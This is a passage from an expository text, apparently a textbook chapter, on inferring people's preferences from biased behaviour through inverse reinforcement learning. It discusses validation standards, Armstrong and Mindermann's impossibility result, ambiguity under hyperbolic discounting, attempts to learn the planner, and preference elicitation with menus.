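The closeness of 54% and 0.59 is also weaker support than it looks, because 54% is a share of people and the model's 0.59 is one observer's confidence. If all 50 participants had reasoned like the model and named the likelier restaurant, all 50 would have said the cafe. The two figures should match only if people choose each answer with probability equal to their confidence in it.

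### Human judges and other standards

Evans and colleagues rely on human judges because they assume that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations, which is plausible for a walk to lunch. Agreement with the judges suggests that the program handles temptation and ignorance much as people do. It cannot show that the inferences are true, because the agent on the map is invented and has no real preferences to check them against. If people tend to see temptation where there is none, a program with the same bias will still agree with them.

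The assumption is also weakest for long, complicated decisions, where everyday experience is a poor guide and the method would be most useful. Evans and colleagues name two priorities for further work, finding a different standard and developing more realistic applications. Even a reliable judge would have to decide which of a person's choices count as errors, a normative question that the next section discusses.

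One alternative is to simulate agents with biases set by the researcher and see whether the program recovers them. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for biases in what drivers pay attention to, using traffic scenes from Waymo's public dataset. The method reliably recovered the biases from sets of 80 simulated drives. But it was given the drivers' rewards in advance, so it did not have to tell a bias from a preference, which is the hard part of Alice's case. The simulated drivers also fit the model by design, so such a test can expose a faulty algorithm but cannot show that real drivers work the same way. The paper leaves validation on human behaviour to future work.

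Another test compares the inferred biases with separate measurements of the same people. *Now or later* fits a reinforcement learning model to students' work over a semester. The inferred discount factors correlated significantly with the students' self-reported impulsivity and procrastination. This is better evidence than agreement with onlookers, because it concerns real people and the questionnaires were not used to fit the model. It supports the estimates of impatience more than the estimates of what the students valued.

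The same study found that effort and the chance of success also mattered for the delays. The textbook's example holds effort fixed and makes success certain, so the only possible explanations for a delay are a low reward, impatience or noise. A student who finds the work exhausting could therefore look impatient. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, include optimal decisions among the possible causes of delay, so a delay need not be a mistake.

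A third standard is prediction in new circumstances. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) jointly infer the preferences and decision errors of language models playing three games about shared resources. The errors include short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move, and random lapses. The discounting is exponential. The researchers gave the models 24 personas with set priorities so that they could compare the inferred preferences with those priorities.

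The inferred preferences broadly matched the personas, though the match varied between models and games. Fitting errors and preferences together predicted unseen choices better than assuming optimal planning, and a model fitted to one game also helped predict choices in the others. Preferences measured with 15 standard tests from economics and psychology did not consistently predict play in the games, so Abels and colleagues do not treat those tests as the truth about what a language model prefers.

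Predicting behavior across games is a much harder test than predicting that Fred will smoke again tomorrow. It would reveal the error in the model that infers enjoyment from 99 days of dull work, but not in the theory that Bob the smoker values smoking, because that theory also makes correct predictions in new situations.

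## What behaviour cannot reveal, and what must be added

Evans and colleagues' program infers Alice's preferences by searching a grid of possible agents, all of which try to get what they value, however impatiently or noisily. Alice's walk gives no reason to exclude other kinds of agent. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what an observer could infer without restricting the kinds of agent considered.

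They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. It contains all of the person's rationality and biases. To give the observer every advantage, they assume it already knows the person's policy π. The observer then looks for a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

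### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

They also construct three simple pairs that fit any policy. Under these pairs, Alice, who stops for a donut on her way to the cafe, could be indifferent, greedy or contrary. An indifferent Alice values nothing and would take the same walk whatever she valued. A greedy Alice gets a reward of 1 for each thing she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A contrary Alice gets −1 for each thing she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

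The contrary Alice is the greedy one with two minus signs added. The same trick works on any explanation, including the sensible one. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

One step from the shop, Naive Alice valued the donut at 1.67 and the cafe at 1.33, so she chose the donut. Reversing the sign of all her utilities changes these values to −1.67 and −1.33. A planner that picks the lowest value would then also choose the donut, and it would make the same choices as Alice everywhere else too.

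| Explanation of Alice's walk | What would be best for her |
|---|---|
| Naive | the cafe |
| Indifferent | anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Greedy | exactly what she does, including the donut |
| Contrary | anything except what she does |
| Naive with both signs reversed | anything but the cafe |

All five predict her behaviour perfectly, but a program that tried to help her would act differently under each. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the program does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. They compare the problem with David Hume's argument that statements about what is the case never settle what ought to be.

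### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often find that many theories fit the data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more probability, typically halving the probability for each extra bit.

They argue that the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits it, because running the planner on the reward computes the policy. Given the policy, a few more lines of code are enough to build the indifferent, greedy or contrary pair, so all three are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

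This result is proved, but it depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the conversions add at most c bits, for some intuitively small c. The result would fail in a language designed to write the true pair as "0" and every other pair in millions of characters. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

The proof also does not settle whether the true pair is simple. Two explanations within c bits of the minimum can still differ greatly in probability. With a prior that halves for each extra bit, a gap of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. If the sensible account of Alice were the simplest, the prior might still strongly favour it over the greedy one.

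Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account of a person's behaviour is not the simplest, but they present this as a conjecture. A sensible account has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need numbers for all such effects. It would also need to define which behaviour counts as biased, and people disagree about that between cultures, within a culture and even with their own earlier judgements. Finally, nobody has found a simple method for inferring values from behaviour, despite a very long search.

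These arguments are plausible but not decisive. Alice's behaviour comes from a brain that may contain something like goals and a way to pursue them. If so, the shortest description of her policy might include her real goals, and the details of her biases would already be part of the policy's complexity. The disagreements between people are better evidence for the conjecture, because they suggest that choosing the sensible pair takes information that is not in the policy.

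The sign-reversed explanation does not depend on the conjecture. Code that picks the lowest value is about as long as code that picks the highest, so the prior barely favours an Alice who likes the cafe over one who hates it and picks the option she values least.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. The greedy Alice is slow to compute because, for every action it considers, the program must work out what Alice would do. But a measure that also counts running time still favours the indifferent Alice, who takes no longer to compute than the policy itself. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

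### Why more observation does not help

In ordinary IRL, observing behaviour in more situations often helps, as a short cut did in the example of the 99 days of boring work. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if environments differ enough in where each action leads, a reward inferred from behaviour in them can be used in a new environment, even if the data do not determine it completely.

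When the planner is unknown, the competing explanations fit the person's behaviour equally well, even though the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including any short cut. Assuming that the person plans the same way everywhere does not rule out the sign-reversed explanation, because its planner is also the same everywhere.

### When the observer knows the bias

Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited data on an agent's behaviour can leave its preferences undetermined, even if the observer knows the planner exactly, including the type of agent, its discount rate and its noise.

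A small invented case shows why. Dana and Eli both discount hyperbolically with k = 1, and each chooses between A and B. For both of them, B pays 1.5 now. For Dana, A pays 0 now and 2 on the next step, while for Eli it pays 1 now and 0 on the next step. Their values for A are

Dana: 0 + 2/2 = 1

Eli: 1 + 0/2 = 1

With α = 1, Dana and Eli each choose B about 62% of the time. Without discounting, A is worth 2 to Dana but only 1 to Eli. A helper that corrects for their impatience should give A to Dana and B to Eli, but it cannot tell from their choices which person it is helping.

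Here, observing another situation does help tell Dana and Eli apart. If everything in A arrives one step later, Dana values A at 2/3 (about 0.67) and Eli values it at 1/2. Both still prefer B, but Dana now chooses B about 70% of the time and Eli about 73%. Telling them apart with 95% reliability would take roughly 2,000 choices. If their choices had almost no noise, one choice would be enough. Given the delayed A or something worth 0.6 now, Dana would choose A and Eli would choose the immediate option. Both tests assume that the delay changes only when A arrives, not how much the person likes A.

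Skalse and Abate's theorems cover softmax versions of Naive, Sophisticated and resolute agents, in a fixed environment where every episode ends within a set number of steps. For Naive and Sophisticated agents, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when, in each state, switching from one to the other changes every action's value by the same amount. For all three types, any reward function produces the same behaviour as some other reward function that has a different best policy under exponential discounting with factor γ, unless γ equals the agent's own weight for a delay of one step, which is 1/(1 + k) for a hyperbolic discounter. This holds in nearly every environment, since it requires only that the agent's actions affect the chance of reaching some state before the episode ends.

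Their proof shows how to build the twin. In their gym example, this means adding 14 to the reward for joining and subtracting 28 from the reward for whatever the person does next, exercising or going home. With k = 1, the 28 counts as 14 when the person decides whether to join, so it cancels the added 14. At the gym, it lowers the rewards of both options equally. The Naive agent therefore still joins and goes home, and the Sophisticated agent still never joins.

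Without discounting, the original rewards (−1 for joining, −16 for exercising and 30 for the later benefits) add up to 13, so the person should join and exercise. The new rewards add up to −1, so the person should not have joined. An observer who sees someone pay for a gym and skip the training cannot tell from this whether they would be better off exercising or not having joined.

The twin would be a strange person who loves signing up and suffers greatly from whatever follows. The theorem proves only that such a reward function exists, and a prior over reward functions could make it very improbable. Evans and colleagues' restaurant examples similarly limit the problem by attaching the utilities to the restaurants themselves. At the door, a donut that gives +10 and then −10 is worth 5, the same as one that gives +5 and then 0. Four steps away, the first is worth 0.33 and the second is worth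 1. If donuts gave Alice +5 and then 0, she would have gone straight to the nearer branch, so her route is evidence about which utilities donuts have for her.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any program that infers preferences needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot supply these assumptions. They point out that people need them too. We regularly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and our judgements often agree, so we must share some assumptions that we did not learn from behaviour alone.

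Evans and colleagues make at least two such assumptions. They leave indifferent and contrary planners off the grid, which gives those planners a prior probability of zero. They also treat the undiscounted utilities as what Alice wants and the discounting as her error. If her view at the shop door were the standard, she would want the donut and there would be no error to correct. The ambiguity that Skalse and Abate found matters mainly to an observer who wants to correct the discounting, because reward functions that produce the same hyperbolic behaviour can imply different best actions only if the discounting changes.

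The experiments in which people judged the same walks therefore test whether the program's normative assumptions match people's. A match matters if the aim is to help people by their own standards.

Looking inside the agent could provide further evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to him and want him to win. Her algorithm might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is high, or estimate it from her opponent's confident manner and call if it is low. Both algorithms call in this hand, but their intermediate steps suggest different goals. To use this evidence, the observer still has to know what each step represents, and the steps in a human brain are not labelled.

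### Learning the planner from data

Restricting the planner to a few known biases is risky because people may have others. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that could explain this behaviour only by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

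Choosing the planner that best predicts behaviour can make inferences about a person's goals less accurate. Milli (2022) constructs an example with nine observations and two models of the person in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*. The observed behaviour is four times as probable under one model as under the other, but that model assigns a lower probability to the true goals (0.125 versus 0.148).

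Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the planner with a neural network. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and also either that the program knows the person's true rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, the program first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

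They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated agent in random 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. The agents were optimal, Naive, Sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, each with and without softmax noise. The program received 8,000 policies. When it was also given some of the rewards, it learned the planner from 7,000 policies and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The score is the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would earn by optimizing for the inferred rewards.

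| Method | All 12 agents | Naive, no noise | Sophisticated, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal agent | 67.0% | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Network, assumes softmax agent | 79.7% | 74.4% | 77.1% |
| Network learns planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| Network learns planner and rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Same, without the optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
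| Exact planner, no bias allowed for | 71.9% | 96.1% | 96.7% |

The 2.6% is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without the assumption that people are roughly good at getting what they want, the network found rewards that were almost useless for helping them.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the errors of an approximate neural planner outweigh the benefit of learning the bias. Their conclusion holds for the Naive and Sophisticated agents without noise, where the exact planner did best although it ignored their biases. But learning the planner was clearly better on average across all 12 agents. The tests may also understate the harm of ignoring time inconsistency. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well if the agent eventually reaches the best square, so it may work less well for Alice, who never reaches the cafe.

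The known rewards would also be difficult to obtain for real people. In a simulation the researcher sets them, but with real people someone has to say what a person wanted in each training task, which again takes a normative judgement.

### Asking before the temptation

Another option is to collect a different kind of evidence. Milli studies a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in which each item x has a commitment utility c(x), its value without temptation, and a temptation utility t(x). The person first chooses a menu and later picks the item on it with the highest c + t. The value of a menu M is

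U(M) = max (c + t) − max t

where each maximum is taken over the items on the menu. The second term is the cost of having tempting items around.

Milli proves that however many choices from menus an observer sees, other preferences that rank the commitment utilities in the opposite order explain them equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dieter has commitment utility c = 2 and temptation utility t = 0 for salad, and c = 1 and t = 3 for cake. The sums are 2 for salad and 4 for cake, so the dieter eats the cake. Someone with c = 1 and t = 1 for salad, and c = 2 and t = 2 for cake, has the same sums and makes the same choices, but really prefers cake.

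Their choices between menus are different. The dieter values a menu with only salad at 2 and a menu with salad and cake at 4 − 3 = 1, and so prefers a restaurant without cake. The cake lover values the same menus at 1 and 4 − 2 = 2. Milli shows that such comparisons can recover all the menu preferences over n items. The number of questions needed grows in proportion to n² log n, or to n log n if a close approximation is enough.

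Beth's detour is a similar choice, made before the donut is close enough to tempt her. The method works only if people foresee their temptations. A Naive dieter could see no harm in a menu with cake on it and so answer wrongly. Asking dieters whether they would rather have only salad or only cake avoids this problem, because they have no later choice to predict. Either way, the observer has assumed that what people want beforehand counts for more than what they want at the table.

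### People who are still learning

People may also choose badly because they have not yet found out what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove what an observer can learn from such a person under two different assumptions.

One possible assumption is that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average amount by which their choices fall short of the best one shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn which action is best by guessing that it is the person's most recent one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the person's own. But no method can guarantee learning the rest of the preferences. For example, someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else, or may like all films equally.

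The other assumption is that the person chooses by softmax and their estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate. Their less preferred choices are then informative. If α = 1 and someone eventually picks thrillers over comedies 73% of the time, thrillers are worth about one unit more to them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer that infers rewards from these frequencies becomes more accurate over time if it knows the noise level and the person learns fast enough. They conjecture, but do not prove, some stronger guarantees about how closely the observer can match the person's choice probabilities.

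Systematic errors can be informative too. Horter and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues in which modelling a person's irrationality allowed better inferences than perfectly rational behaviour would have.

Neither of the assumptions made by Abdel Sadek and colleagues fits Fred the smoker. He already knows what smoking does to him, and, measured by his undiscounted utilities, he loses as much on the thousandth day as on the first.
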